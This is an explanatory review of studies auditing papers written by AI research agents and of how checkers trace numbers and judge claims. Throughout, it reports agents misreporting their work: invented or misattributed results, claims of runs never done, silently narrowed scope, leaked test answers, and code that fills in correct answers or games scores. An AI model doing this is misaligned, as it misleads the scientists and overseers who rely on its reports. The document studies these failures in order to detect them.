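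Each problem had an integrity rubric with items such as whether the described method matched the code and whether the reported numbers could be traced to the logs. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics and task descriptions, and the scientists edited them. GPT-6-Astra judged every submission four times. A submission satisfied an item if at least three of the four judgments were positive, and it passed the integrity check only if it satisfied every item.

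Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed. The table also shows how many would have passed if satisfying 90% of the items had been enough.

| Agent | Passed, out of 15 | Would pass at 90% | Items satisfied | Paper and code disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 |
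| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.7% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

The all-or-nothing rule is strict because the rubrics averaged about 18 items. If items failed independently, an agent that satisfied 96% of them would pass only about half of its papers (0.96¹⁸ ≈ 0.48). The rule makes a large difference to the top three agents, but not to the other six, which missed at least a third of the items on average. The difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that failure rates can drop quickly from one model to the next.

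Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping categories:

| Type of failure | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code disagree | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| Data reserved for the final test influenced development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of a baseline (an existing method used for comparison) | 15 |
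| The code contains results that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

These categories account for at most two of GPT-6-Astra's four failures, and the paper doesn't explain the others.

Lee and colleagues call the submissions that failed "not honest", but a failed item doesn't show that the agent meant to mislead anyone. Some of the errors the judge recorded are small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Other errors could matter a great deal. For example, one paper described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied.

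Only one of the benchmark's 135 submissions was complete, and none met the scientists' standards. In 128, required files or records were missing or inadequate. These included a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs, which is the record a checker most needs to establish what the agent had said it would do.

### Why the agents' own checks missed the problems

Many of the agents did check their work before submitting it. To see why this didn't help, Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent judged its own work too leniently, for example by treating a narrow check as proof that the whole task was done. In 34, it noticed that it hadn't met a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of continuing to work on it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

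In one example of a lenient check, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at settings 6 and 7, but its launch program included them only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a checker to confirm that every run had finished. The checker took its list of runs from the launch program, so it reported "41/41" complete even though four planned runs had never been scheduled. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews. A checker that took its list from the plan would have found the missing runs.

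Another agent had to test a method for quantum simulation on two arrangements of qubits. For one arrangement, it skipped the two runs that needed the most computation, arguing that their results had to equal those of runs it had already done. It had confirmed this equality on two smaller problems. Its script for filling in the tables then copied the existing numbers into the empty cells. The agent recorded all this in its log of attempts, so the code matched its revised plan. But the task required the actual runs, and the agent's final check covered only the other arrangement.

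Changing the test after seeing the results can matter as much as changing the experiment. In a study of laser beams in plasma, Claude Opus 4.8 said in advance that its small simulations should match a reference result to within 0.30 on its chosen error measure. Two of the four comparisons failed, the worst with an error of 0.81. The agent then argued that the original test rested on a false assumption and that the simulations should be compared with its own scaled-down model, where three of the four passed. The paper disclosed the original failure, so readers can at least judge the argument.

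Some agents don't disclose that they did not apply their own rule for judging a result. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research projects in which an independent rerun reproduced every number in the agents' first drafts. In one project, the agent had written a rule in advance for deciding whether an improvement was real. Random controls then produced changes as large as the supposed improvement, but the abstract presented the improvement without applying the rule. The agent withdrew the claim after a reviewer pointed this out. Checking the numbers alone would not have revealed the problem, because they were all correct.

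### Numbers from the wrong experiment

A reported number can be wrong because the agent invented it or because it took a real number from the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which error was more common in the *Into the Unknown* submissions.

A reanalysis grouped the 540 judgments, four for each submission, by type of rubric item. Items about whether the code matched the paper failed 52% of the time, and items about whether numbers could be traced failed 38%. Items about following the method stated in advance, which come closest to measuring departures, failed 27% of the time, and items about hard-coded results failed only 1%. The judge therefore mostly found papers that misdescribed real work. Agents that ran for longer had lower integrity scores, but this association disappeared after adjusting for the agent and the task.

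Alfaqeeh and colleagues then took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for the source of each one in the agent's files. After they set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 211 remained. They could trace 158 to the result that the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the files only as something else, and six didn't appear at all. The sample wasn't fully random, but after correcting for that, the researchers estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files. Here are some examples:

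| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run |
| 1.57 times as many quantum operations | The duration of a step, 1.57 seconds |

The 81% is weaker evidence against invention than it seems. An agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by accident. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often by slightly changing reported numbers to make them wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched an entry in the files. People searching the files might therefore have found most of the unsupported numbers even if the agents had invented them all.

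What the numbers matched is better evidence. Reporting a baseline's fidelity as the new method's looks like a mix-up, whereas a match with a timer looks like a coincidence. The researchers say that only a few numbers matched unrelated lines such as timers, so mix-ups do seem to have been common, but their exact share is uncertain because the researchers don't give a count for each pattern. The six numbers that didn't appear in the files weren't necessarily invented either. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others without saving them.

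The labels seem fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% of them (kappa 0.89), though both were on the research team.

### Tracing a number to its run

One automatic check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. This search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other, because it can't distinguish a baseline's result from the new method's. A checker needs provenance, the link from each number to the run that produced it.

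Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for this link without using a language model. It searches only result files and logs, because a number in the agent's notes or code doesn't show that an experiment produced it. When it finds a matching number, it compares the words around the number in the paper with the words in the file:

score = shared words / √(words in either place × words in the paper's context)

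Suppose a paper contains the sentence "The fitted half-life is 5.27 years", and a file called `fit` contains the entry `half_life_years: 5.271`. The important words in the sentence are "fitted", "half", "life" and "years", and those in the file are "fit", "half", "life" and "years". Three of the five different words appear in both, so the score is 3/√(5 × 4) ≈ 0.67. A timer entry of 5.27 seconds would share no words and score zero. The program requires a score of at least 0.12.

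The program then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, from 5.17 to 5.37, and certifies the original number only if it scores higher than all of them. This guards against chance matches in a file with many similar results. The program certified 1.3% of deliberately altered numbers, compared with the 19% it would have certified without this test.

The next table compares the program's verdicts with the human labels. The bottom row gives the published totals, and the middle row follows from them.

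| | People could trace it | People could not trace it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 78 | 7 | 85 |
| Not certified | 80 | 46 | 126 |
| All numbers | 158 | 53 | 211 |

A certificate is strong evidence, since 78 of 85 (92%) were correct. But people could trace 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers (63%), so a missing certificate is not evidence that a number is false.

The sample deliberately included extra certified numbers, so the proportions in an ordinary paper would be different. In the sample reserved for the final test, the program certified an estimated 23% of all numbers, and 57% of the rest were traceable. Out of every 100 numbers, rejecting the 77 uncertified ones would remove about 33 untraceable numbers but also about 44 traceable ones.

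The program often misses good numbers for mundane reasons. When a sentence reports several results, many of its words don't match any single entry, which lowers the score. In a large grid of similar results, the altered numbers may match as well as the original. Sometimes a vaguely named entry or a log line scores higher than the correct source.

A language model makes the opposite mistake and accepts too many unsupported numbers. Given the same evidence as the human labellers, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones (36%), while the program accepted seven (13%). Of the 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. It therefore makes sense to use both methods and have a person check the numbers on which they disagree.

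Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, tested a research system called XCIENTIST for "claim drift", which counts both confirmed mismatches and claims that nobody could verify. They reported it in 3.6–16.7% of the claims they audited. XCIENTIST had lower rates than three other systems, but mostly because it left fewer claims unverifiable, so the comparison is better evidence of its record-keeping than of how often its claims were wrong.

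A certificate also doesn't show that the method was right. If the script with the wrong `polyfit` weights saved its result as `weighted_mean: 10.12`, and the paper reported a weighted mean of 10.12, the program could correctly certify the number because it came from the run that the paper describes, even though that run used the wrong weights. The mistake could be found only by comparing the method with the code.

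The checks also need files that are often unavailable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, 83% of the systems release code, but only 38% release execution traces and the random seeds needed to repeat a run exactly. Without these records, a reader may be able to check the method but not where the numbers came from.

### The judge was also a contestant

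GPT-6-Astra judged the *Into the Unknown* submissions, including its own, and ranked first. Language models sometimes favor their own writing, so it is reasonable to suspect bias. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6-Astra as the judge because it was consistent, but a consistent judge can still be biased. When they had two models each judge 52 submissions four times, all four of GPT-6-Astra's judgments agreed on the integrity check for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

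The researchers also compared the grading with the scientists' own opinions of some of the papers. The grading agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had achieved the goal of the follow-up. But the researchers didn't ask the scientists whether a paper matched its code, so this comparison doesn't tell us much about the integrity verdicts.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues repeated the grading of 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, which was also a contestant. Claude used the same instructions and rubric but ran in different software. It passed 12 submissions, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed six in the original grading. The two graders agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6-Astra passed one.

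| Developer of the agent | Submissions | Items failed by GPT-6-Astra | Items failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude was more lenient with every group, and most lenient with Anthropic's agents. A judge that favours its own developer would produce this pattern, but with only 30 submissions the difference in leniency between groups could easily be chance. Both judges ranked the groups in the same order, so OpenAI's lead probably isn't just due to using an OpenAI model as a judge.

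The provenance program's results support this conclusion. On the submissions it could process, it certified an average of 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other agents. The figure for GPT-6-Astra comes from four papers.

The number of passes is much less certain than the order. As a judge, Claude failed on average only 5.4 percentage points fewer items per submission than the other judge. But a single failed item is enough to fail a paper, so this small difference was associated with twice as many passes. Nobody examined the items on which the judges disagreed, so we don't know which was more accurate. We can't simply double the 21 passes in the full benchmark, because the 30 submissions weren't a simple random sample and Claude judged most of them only once.

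A judge can also give a high score because it checks only a few numbers. GPT-6-Astra rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers highly, but the provenance program certified only 14% of their numbers. The rubrics had about 2.4 items per submission on tracing numbers, so the researchers hypothesize that the judge checked the main results, which were correct, and missed problems elsewhere. The program's rate may also be too low, because some of the 14 uncertified numbers that the researchers read were traceable but came from crowded sentences. Others didn't appear in any file.

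### What reviewers find when they can see the code

Reviewers usually receive a paper without the agent's working files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-generated research. Half of the cases were flawed. When the auditors had only the paper, they were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. When they also had the working files, they were right 81.5% of the time.

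*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with ResearchArena, a simple system that lets coding agents choose a research question, run experiments and write a paper. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each wrote 39 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, between the averages for human papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). When AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, the average fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex. Different reviewers produced the two sets of scores, so the drop doesn't come entirely from access to the code.

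The researchers also inspected every paper themselves, along with its files:

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of planned experiments | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments don't match the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

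(The paper's introduction mistakenly gives Kimi's 72% as its rate of departures from the plan.)

Eight of Codex's 39 papers had experiments that didn't match the plan, but only two misdescribed the code or results. So in at least six papers, Codex changed or dropped part of the plan without the researchers finding a misreport. Kimi Code had 13 papers that didn't match the plan and 30 that misdescribed the work, so at least 17 contained a misreport even though the researchers found no departure from the plan. Checking for only one of these problems would therefore have missed papers that had only the other.

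The cases range from exaggeration to invention. Claude Code claimed to have tested a result about compilers on 87 programs, but its files supported only 20. The code for one of Kimi Code's papers produced the "results" by adding random variation to target scores written into the code, and several analyses in that paper had no code. Such invention was rare in *Into the Unknown*, which tested newer models on different problems, so how often agents invent numbers probably depends heavily on the model.

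The AI reviewers in ResearchArena also differed in strictness. On the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7. A paper's score can therefore depend more on which agent reviews it than on whether the reviewer sees the code.

*ScientistOne* audited 25 agent-written papers and found 95 mismatches between the described method and the code. In 49 of them, a described component was missing, broken or replaced with a trivial substitute. In another 37, the code used a fundamentally different kind of algorithm, for example simulated annealing (a search that sometimes accepts worse solutions to avoid getting stuck) instead of the iterated local search named in the paper. The other nine involved deceptive dummy code, including code written to raise a score without solving the problem.

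*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two research projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the code they had committed or the raw exchanges with the model, all of which were examined. The agents began with more attractive claims and dropped them when the results turned out negative. Two projects are too few to estimate a rate of misreporting, but they show that an agent that changes its conclusion during a project can report the new one in its paper.

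### Comparison with human papers

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues looked for similar problems in human research. They took a random sample of 100 papers with experiments from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Their system, AuditOwl, has an AI agent compare each paper with its code, then separately tries to refute every problem the agent reports.

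Code was available for 87 of the papers. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in them (a median of seven per paper) and rated 388 as medium or high severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect, and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial. AuditOwl also tried to trace results to the code behind them, and succeeded for every result it tried in only 8% of papers.

AuditOwl counts discrepancies, while the 114 failures out of 135 in *Into the Unknown* are submissions with at least one failed item, so the two results aren't directly comparable. At least half of the human papers with code had seven or more discrepancies, so they would also fail a rule that allowed none. They might still pass the integrity rubric, because many of AuditOwl's findings concern incomplete code. For example, a researcher may have run an experiment exactly as described but left the script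 out of the public release.

The available files differ too. The judge in *Into the Unknown* could search an agent's whole working directory, including its logs, and find that the agent had run nine repetitions instead of ten. Human researchers usually publish a tidied version of their code, which may not show that a run is missing, so AuditOwl could overlook a misreport that would have been obvious in an agent's files. The human papers had also passed peer review, whereas the benchmark counted every submission from the agents, and the two groups mostly worked in different fields.

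Human papers contain some of the same kinds of discrepancies as agents' papers. *ReproBridge* (2026), another audit of machine-learning research, describes a paper that gives a learning rate (the size of the steps a model takes during training) of 0.0001, while the code and 171 saved configuration files use 0.001. The audit distinguishes such contradictions from missing code and from details the paper doesn't mention. It also cautions that a discrepancy alone doesn't show how much the result would change. Finding out requires running the experiment both ways.

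A fair comparison would have one auditor check papers by people and by agents on the same problems, with equally complete files and no indication of who wrote which. ResearchArena scored both kinds of paper on one scale, but its reviewer could see only the text. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison with a reviewer who could also see the code.

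## Deciding which of the agent's conclusions to accept

A mismatch between an agent's code and its reasoning rarely invalidates every conclusion in a paper. The agent may report a dozen conclusions, only two of which depend on the mismatched code. A checker therefore has to judge each conclusion separately.

### From a departure to a decision

For each departure, the checker can take three steps:

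1. Find the claims that depend on the departing lines, by following the values they produce through the later code and the output files to the report. Provenance records make this much quicker.
2. Correct only those lines, so that the code carries out the stated method, and run it again on the same data.
3. Keep an affected claim if the new result supports it. Restate it for the method the agent actually used if that method is sound and the narrower claim is still worth making. Otherwise, withdraw it.

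The second step requires corrected code, because rerunning the agent's script unchanged only shows that it gives the same answer twice. *No. 034* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, mentions an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. Although 85% were computationally reproducible, 26 of the 110 contained substantive coding errors.

Suppose the agent with the measurements 10 ± 1 and 12 ± 2 promised an inverse-variance weighted mean, coded a plain mean and reported: "The weighted mean is 11.0, so the true value exceeds 10.5." The checker needs the standard error of each mean:

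error of the plain mean = √(1² + 2²) / 2 ≈ 1.12

error of the weighted mean = 1 / √(1/1² + 1/2²) ≈ 0.89

The report might contain other claims too, and the departure affects them differently:

| Claim | With the plain mean (11.0 ± 1.12) | With the stated method (10.4 ± 0.89) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two laboratories' results are compatible | Doesn't use the mean | Doesn't use the mean | Keep |
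| The weighted mean is 11.0 | 11.0 is the plain mean | 10.4 | Correct the number, or call it a plain mean |
| The true value exceeds 8 | 2.7 standard errors above 8 | 2.7 standard errors above 8 | Keep |
| The true value exceeds 10.5 | 0.45 standard errors above 10.5 | 0.11 standard errors below 10.5 | Withdraw |

Neither mean settles whether the true value exceeds 10.5, although the departure moved the mean from one side of 10.5 to the other. If the errors follow a bell curve and we know nothing else about the true value, the chance that it exceeds 10.5 is about 67% using the plain mean and about 46% using the weighted mean. The claim that the true value exceeds 10.5 would have been unjustified even if the agent had openly planned to use a plain mean, and the claim that it is below 10.5 would be just as wrong.

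Restating a conclusion works better when the agent used a weaker but legitimate method. If it shrank its images to 64 × 64 pixels, it can still report how accurate the network was on images of that size, though not on the originals. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) includes a similar rule in its "study contract", an approved plan that limits the scope of each claim. For example, if a study lacks the required test at an outside site, the agent may report its benchmark result but not claim that the method works at several sites.

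A checker who has both results should normally accept the one from the stated method, even if the other is more attractive, because the agent committed to that method before seeing the answer. The checker should also report the other result alongside it. The exception is when the stated method is wrong. If the agent wrote "weight each value by its error" but coded the correct formula, the checker should keep the code's result of 10.4 and correct the description.

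### Matching code can still support a wrong conclusion

The procedure removes errors caused by the code departing from the stated method, but that method or the agent's interpretation may also be wrong. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) calls one version of this problem "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". The agents in this study used a simulated detector buried in ice. Electrons and muons (heavier relatives of the electron) both produce flashes of light, and the agents had to find a way to use the photons' arrival times to tell the two particles apart.

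One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive almost immediately:

early fraction = photons arriving within W of the first photon / all photons in the event

With W set to one nanosecond and the detector 10 metres away, the early fraction averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Three of the five agents that received no hints instead computed the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. This also separated the particles at 10 metres, but in the opposite direction, with 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst.

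The difference came from the number of photons. An electron event typically registered 114 photons and a muon event 14, so an electron event was more likely to include a few very late ones. If most photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds but one takes 80, the first quarter of the range lasts 20 nanoseconds and contains nearly all of them. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons per event, both averages were 0.51.

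Comparing the code with the stated definition would probably not have caught this mistake, because the agents did compute a share of each event's time range. A checker could accept the claim that this measure separates the particles at 10 metres, but would have to reject the explanation. Anyone who relied on the explanation would expect the measure to work at distances where it fails.

Eulig found that the result looked right but the reasoning was wrong in four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. The conference abstract of *Position* gives the Gemini figure as four of eight, but the full paper excludes one of those runs because its result was also wrong. In that run, the agent claimed near-complete separation when its own data showed a result close to chance.

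An agent that handles one claim carefully can still be careless about the next, as happened in one of the Opus runs. The prompt included a false statement about which particle has the higher early fraction, and the agent rejected it because it contradicted the data. The agent then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and justified it by claiming that muon light has an intrinsic spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 at 10 metres.

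Eulig proposes a simple test for such explanations. The checker uses the explanation to predict what will happen under a condition that the agent didn't cite as support, then looks up or simulates the result. This test exposes four of the seven cases. The other three need a comparison with a measure already known to work, which a checker won't have for a new problem. Eulig designed both tests after finding the seven cases, so whether they work on new ones is unknown. An explanation can also pass and still be wrong. One person classified all 28 runs, which are too few to show how common the problem is.

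*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) found similar problems with CMBAgent, a system for cosmology, on 18 tasks, 14 of which involved calculations with an established program called CAMB. CMBAgent averaged 0.85 out of 1 when it could consult the program's documentation and 0.15 when it couldn't. Without the documentation, about 47% of attempts ran with mostly correct settings but produced inaccurate results. Even with the documentation, in most attempts at one task CMBAgent omitted an option that controls the units, which made the answer wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

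The other four tasks resembled real research. In one, the agent had to use the distances and redshifts of exploding stars to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding. All four completed runs gave a dark energy share within 0.15 standard errors of the published 0.72. But these data can't determine the Hubble constant unless we already know how bright the stars really are. Raising the constant by 10% reduces every star's calculated distance by the same proportion, and so does assuming that the stars are about 0.21 magnitudes fainter.

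The agent reported the Hubble constant as a measurement, although the data didn't measure it. Rawat and Flek say the agent added this quantity without permission, but the prompt in their appendix asks for it, so the fault lay in the request and the missing warning. They attribute the reported value to the range the agent allowed, from 50 to 90, but it might instead reflect a brightness already assumed in the distances. A checker should keep the dark energy result and withdraw the Hubble constant.

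Repeating a run sometimes exposes such a problem. When CMBAgent estimated the mass of dark matter around a galaxy, five runs gave answers that differed by a factor of up to about 800. The agent never warned that the data left the mass poorly determined, although in one run it noted a sign of this. Repetition is less useful when the agent makes the same assumption in every run. To test for that, *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) plants errors in the written specification instead of the code, so an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will produce a faulty model.

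Results that agree with published values may still contain an error. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, had agents reproduce X-ray measurements of Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. All 14 quantities agreed with the published values to within three standard errors, but all ten measures of how strongly the X-rays were polarised were lower than published, by 0.2 to 2.4 standard errors. The agents reported this pattern but didn't find its cause, which a related project traced to the way the analysis weighted individual events. The angles agreed to within half a standard error, so the paper's conclusions about geometry are better supported than its measurements of polarisation strength.

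### Does it matter how the agent reached its answer?

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correct result isn't enough if the agent reached it by poor reasoning. The paper reports more than 25,000 runs with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks came from eight fields and ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown metals in a solution.

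For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked the steps that depended on each other. The researchers then searched these maps for patterns:

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
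| The agent revises a belief after evidence refutes it | 26% |
| Several independent tests support one hypothesis | 7% |

Their argument starts from the traditional idea that knowledge is justified true belief. A lucky guess can be true, but it isn't knowledge because nothing justifies it. They hold that the process behind a scientific result determines whether the result is justified. They argue that these agents' process does not justify their results, because the agents often ignore evidence and leave hypotheses untested. On this view, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

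The repeated runs support the worry about the next answer. In the tasks on identifying substances, the probability of succeeding on all of four to six attempts was below 5%. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a more direct test, which changed the evidence instead of labelling the reasoning. When the researchers withdrew the data behind the correct answer, the agent said in only 35% of runs that the remaining data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs it gave the original answer anyway. When they reversed the evidence, the agent changed its answer to match in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. The models tested included Claude Opus 5.5, so the problem isn't confined to older models.

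The percentages from the traces are harder to interpret. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to refute, so the 26% figure would be low even for a perfect scientist who often guessed correctly. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in routine computational work, where the best agents came close to the maximum score on the more guided tasks, so some of that evidence was probably unimportant. The labels seem reasonably reliable, since the model's labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time on 25 traces, but this doesn't show that the patterns cause wrong answers.

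The opposing view is that checked code and data can justify a result however the agent found it. People sometimes reach good ideas through bad reasoning, and a mathematical proof is just as valid if its author found it by accident. If a checker confirms that the data are genuine, the method is appropriate and the code carries it out, the agent's muddled reasoning does not make the result less justified.

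Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that knowledge from these agents "cannot be justified by the process that generated it", which leaves open that a later check could justify it. Zhou goes further and treats unreliable reasoning as a reason to check outputs. In an earlier study that Zhou cites, the most common failure was that the agent noticed a flaw in its own work but still reported the unrevised conclusion. This happened in 82.5% of analyses. Asking such an agent to reflect more carefully may improve its criticism but not its results.

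Which view is right depends on the claim:

| Claim | What can justify it | What the checker needs to know about the process |
|---|---|---|
| The weighted mean of these two measurements is 10.4 | Recalculating it | Nothing |
| This program gives correct answers for these inputs | Tests of every input, or a proof | Nothing |
| The difference between two groups is statistically significant | The data and an appropriate test | How many analyses the agent tried |
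| A search found no other solutions | A sufficiently thorough search | Where the agent looked |
| The effect will also occur under new conditions | Tests under those conditions, or a well-supported explanation | Which conditions the agent tested, and why it expects the effect elsewhere |

Once somebody has checked the result, the agent's process doesn't matter for the first two claims, but it is part of the evidence for the third. If an agent runs 20 independent analyses on pure noise, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. The code and data for that analysis could be flawless, and a checker who saw nothing else would accept a false result.

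When an agent has run 20 analyses and reported only the best one, the checker needs either a complete execution log or fresh data. The log doesn't have to contain good scientific reasoning, because an agent could reason badly throughout and still leave an accurate record of all 20 analyses. Fresh data work because repeating the chosen analysis on them removes the advantage of having picked the best of 20.

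The process view is most persuasive for claims about new conditions, since nobody can check every condition in advance. Eulig accepts that checking outcomes may be enough when a method will be used on the same kind of data it was tested on. With the light detector, though, a scientist would want to know whether the measure works at distances the agent never tried. Even then, a careful trace wouldn't justify the claim by itself, but it would give the checker a better explanation to test.

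### Can other models do the checking?

Language models are getting much better at finding errors in papers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured this with CRED, a classification of errors in research on the effects of government policies. They needed an automatic checker because their project had generated 1,000 economics papers, too many to review by hand. Their main measure was recall, the share of known errors that a model finds. Recall rose from about 30% for the first reasoning models to about 83% for the best models some 18 months later, in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%.

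The 99% recall applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall falls when a paper contains several, and the models' confidence scores are too unreliable for deciding when a person can skip the review. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision, the share of reported errors that are real, but with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so we don't know from these results how many false alarms accompany the 99% recall. The results don't cover errors that the classification leaves out.

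The model's recall on natural errors strongly affects how many of the papers it passes are faulty. Suppose 500 of 1,000 papers each contain a serious error, and the model correctly passes 400 of the 500 sound papers. With 99% recall, it would miss five faulty papers, so about 1% of the 405 papers it passed would be faulty. If its recall on natural errors were only 80%, it would miss 100, and 20% of the 500 papers it passed would be faulty.

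Planted errors can be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models found the first set too easily for it to be useful in comparing them, and the benchmark became difficult only when its creators deleted important information instead of just inserting mistakes. Waks and Glocker found a similar contrast when they planted eight faults in packages of research files and showed the packages to 18 model judges. At least 16 judges caught each fault that left a visible contradiction, such as unequal computing budgets for two methods. Only two judges flagged a missing statement of how the data were divided, and only one flagged a missing results file.

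Many of the judges sensibly declined to give a verdict because they hadn't seen the full approved plan. The same files can be complete under one plan and incomplete under another, so a model that checks an agent's work needs the dated list of commitments as well as the paper and code.

How many errors an AI reviewer finds also depends on the model it uses. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and also tested the reviewers on clean copies. According to Torres, changing only the model changed the detection rate by 50 percentage points. CRED's 99% is therefore no guide to what another model would find.

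False alarms can also waste a lot of expert time. In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that human experts quickly identified many of these as mistakes by the AI. One supposed error was a statement that simulations matched observations, which an astrophysicist judged perhaps generous but backed by evidence.

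Running the code makes a model's criticism much more useful. The experiment with 936 research agents that Maier describes is an unusually large test of this. Torres (2026, *No. 036*) identifies its preprint as *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, published on 19 November. The agents worked for 12 weeks in 35 laboratories run by people and reviewed one another's studies, including for a journal that one laboratory founded.

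Reviewers that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the weakness. Such reviewers are poorly suited to deciding which conclusions to accept, because a restated claim often differs from the original only in stating what the agent actually did.

One agent editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data:

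| Reviewers' rating of the criticism | Criticisms tested | Overturned the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Half of the major criticisms didn't change the main conclusion, but a fifth of the minor ones did. A checker therefore shouldn't decide whether to keep a claim based only on whether a reviewer calls a problem major or minor. The test doesn't cover flaws that no reviewer mentioned, and a faulty script could also overturn a sound conclusion.

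Reading the code helped as well. When the journal's reviewers were unavailable, its editor examined the code of three submissions and found a mismatch with the claims in each within 15 minutes. In one, the script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study and found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, the result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

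The agents were less reliable when they had to interpret numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. This is the same mistake as concluding from a weighted mean of 10.4 ± 0.89 that the true value can't exceed 10.5. Rerunning the code would not correct this mistake, because it would only reproduce the number.

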